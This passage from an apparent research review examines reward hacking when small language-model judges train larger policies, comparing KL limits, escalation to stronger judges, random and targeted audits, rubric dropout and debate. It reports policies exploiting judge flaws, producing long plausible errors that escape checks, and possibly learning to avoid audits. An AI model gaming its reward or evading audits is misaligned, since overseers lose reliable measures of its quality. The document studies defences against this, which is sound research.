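The length experiment is limited evidence for the objection. Accuracy may have dropped simply because a policy under pressure to be brief has less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which need only a letter, did not change. The judge was also larger than the policy. But a length penalty did harm with a tiny judge too. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues added one when training the 1.7B Qwen policy under its 1.7B judge. In evaluations by two Gemma models, the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's 60.4% of the time, compared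 with 66.6% without the penalty. The penalty had seemed well calibrated after 150 steps, when answers averaged 230 tokens, but by step 600 the average had fallen to 152.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A developer can try to limit how far a policy exploits a judge's remaining flaws. The policy is most likely to first exploit errors that it often makes and the judge often accepts. A limit on KL divergence helps against every kind of error because it restricts how much more often the policy can produce any kind of response, and it requires no extra judge calls.

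But the limit protects mainly against rare flaws. Raising the share of answers that contain a trick from p₀ to p requires a KL divergence of at least:

p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

If a trick starts in 2% of answers, spreading it to every answer takes ln 50 = 3.9 nats, so a limit of 4 nats would not prevent it. The same limit would keep a trick that starts in one answer in a million from spreading beyond about a third of answers. The policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* moved more than 100 nats, far enough to spread almost any trick to every answer.

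A strict limit also blocks real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping training earlier.

### Asking a stronger judge about uncertain cases

Another option is to let the tiny judge handle clear cases and send close ones to a stronger judge. In the two-cue illustration, the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, and the tiny judge's assessment of the content is right in 60%. The two cues disagree in 47% of pairs. The tiny judge's scores are close in those pairs, so they would go to the stronger judge.

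If a larger judge that is right 85% of the time decides those pairs, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 79%. Using the larger judge for every pair would give 85%. With a 0.6B small judge and an 8B larger judge, sending 47% of pairs to the larger one takes a little over half the compute of using it for every pair, and achieves 70% of the accuracy gain.

Errors remain in 21% of pairs. In 7%, the larger judge picks the wrong answer. In the other 14%, the worse answer is longer and plausible enough that the tiny judge scores it far above the better one, so the pair is never sent to the larger judge. Training would make this worse, because a policy that learns to produce long, plausible errors would have fewer of its answers checked by the larger judge.

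Comparing two tiny judges can catch some confident errors, as long as the judges have different biases. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending an answer to the gold judges whenever the Qwen judge scored it well above what the Llama judge did. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the starting policy's answers.

### Auditing at random

Wang and colleagues also audited answers at random. An unaudited answer received the tiny judge's score. An audited one received the gold score, minus a fine if the tiny judge had overrated it by more than a set tolerance:

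reward = gold score − F × (overrating − tolerance)

Suppose an answer has a gold score of 0.5 and the tiny judge overrates it by 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.8 by 0.7. With F = 5, an audited answer is fined 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and receives −3. With F = 50, it is fined 35 and receives −34.5. If the smaller fine applies to 20% of such answers and the larger one to 2%, the expected fine is 0.7 in both cases.

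The researchers held this expected fine constant and varied the audit rate. They measured success by how often the Gemma models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, because the gold score was now part of the training reward. The last column gives the share of the gap between no audits and full gold reward that each condition closed:

| Condition | Audited, % | Gold-scored answers per run | Win rate, % | Gap closed, % |
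|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 0 | 66.6 | 0 |
| Random, F = 50 | 2 | 6,000 | 67.2 | 7 |
| Random, F = 20 | 5 | 15,000 | 70.9 | 47 |
| Random, F = 5 | 20 | 61,000 | 71.4 | 53 |
| Random, no fine | 5 | 15,000 | 68.0 | 15 |
| Judges disagree, F = 20 | 8 | 25,000 | 73.1 | 71 |
| Gold reward throughout | 100 | 307,000 | 75.7 | 100 |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% added about 4 percentage points to the win rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare, severe fines may have worked badly because they made training unstable. At the 2% rate, a few heavily fined answers dominated each update.

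Frequent audits also bring more of the gold score into training, which could improve the policy even without fines. At the 5% audit rate, using the gold score without fines added 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 with fines. The researchers conclude that deterrence matters more than the extra information. They didn't run the same check at 20%, where four times as many answers receive the gold score.

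Targeted audits at 8% gave a better result than random audits at 20%, with fewer than half as many gold-scored answers. They also scored 2.3 points higher than random audits at 5%, but the interval included zero, so that advantage is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe random audits as no less efficient than targeted ones, since both added about 0.27 points per thousand audits. However, this compares random audits at 5% with targeted ones at 8%, and the return on random audits was falling quickly by then.

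Targeting has other drawbacks. The two tiny judges disagreed more as the policy changed, which pushed the audit rate from the planned 5% to 8%. About 3.7% more answers than expected also fell just below the audit threshold. This could mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, though the evidence is weak.

Combining the two tiny judges without a stronger one did not help. When each answer received the lower of their two scores, the win rate fell to 61.4% and the average answer grew to 728 tokens.

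### Varying what the judge rewards

Some generative judges mark an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model being trained couldn't reliably earn credit for any one of them. The reward used the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, which kept their scores comparable. The judge still marked the full list in one call, so the method required no extra judging.

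The method can fail when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised that chance to 50% and further improved the results.

GPT-4o mini set the reward, and a stronger Claude model graded answers to questions from other datasets. These are the stronger model's average scores late in training, in per cent:

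| Policy | Medical, all criteria | Medical, about half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. In all six comparisons, the best score during ordinary training was higher than the late average with dropout. For the 8B policy on science questions, that best score was 67.5%. A developer able to have the stronger model grade a sample of answers at regular intervals would do better to stop ordinary training at its peak than to use dropout.

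The method also needs a judge that can apply a list of criteria, so it does not work with a scalar-head reward model, which has no separate criteria to drop. Yang and colleagues did not test a tiny judge.

### Debate

In debate, a second model argues against an answer before the judge decides. This may help a judge that is too weak to find an error alone but can recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* applies this to the small Gemini judge and larger policy described earlier. Without debate, the policy's accuracy peaked about 5 points below what it reached by training on checked answers. Debate could therefore improve accuracy by up to about 5 points over stopping at that peak, and by more over a run that continued past it.

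It's unclear whether debate would help a tiny judge. The Gemini judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and a judge that can't follow the arguments may favour the more persuasive side. Debate also requires a capable model to write extra text for each verdict, which could cost more than the judging.

### Would a larger judge be simpler?

For a small policy, a larger judge may need little enough compute to be used throughout training, which would make these measures unnecessary. A run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* scores about 307,000 answers. At roughly 600 tokens each, including the prompt, an 8B judge needs about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations to score them. An A100 chip at a third of its peak speed would take about eight hours. The training run used four such chips for seven to nine hours, so an 8B judge would add about a quarter to the total chip-hours. Audits make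 more sense when the stronger judge is a person or an expensive commercial model. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger model cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

Size alone doesn't remove a bias that comes from the data. When *Patterning in Practice* trained Gemma judges with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the same unmodified pairs, they scored 41.5%, 42.4% and 44.3% on Hard. The reweighted 2B judge scored 57.6% on Hard but 68.3% on RewardBench 2, where the ordinary 27B judge scored 79.4%. Size improved accuracy in general, while reweighting mainly reduced the influence of style. The Qwen3 judges gained 15 points on Hard between 0.6B and 8B, but their developer had already selected the training pairs carefully.

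Reweighting also takes a lot of compute. Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, more than the roughly 1,280 hours that all the experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* took on older A100s. The weights carry over within a model family, so a developer could compute them once and use them for several judges.

Training the same tiny judge on more data may be a better use of gold scores than audits. Wang and colleagues found that the unearned share of the proxy gain in best-of-64 selection fell from 42% with judges trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Creating the whole pool of pairs required gold scores for about 120,000 answers, roughly as many as two runs with 20% audits, and the resulting judge can be reused in any number of runs. The judge in the audit experiment had trained on only 3,000 pairs. The researchers did not run reinforcement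 learning with the 80,000-pair judges, so it's unknown how much audits would add to a tiny judge trained as well as possible.
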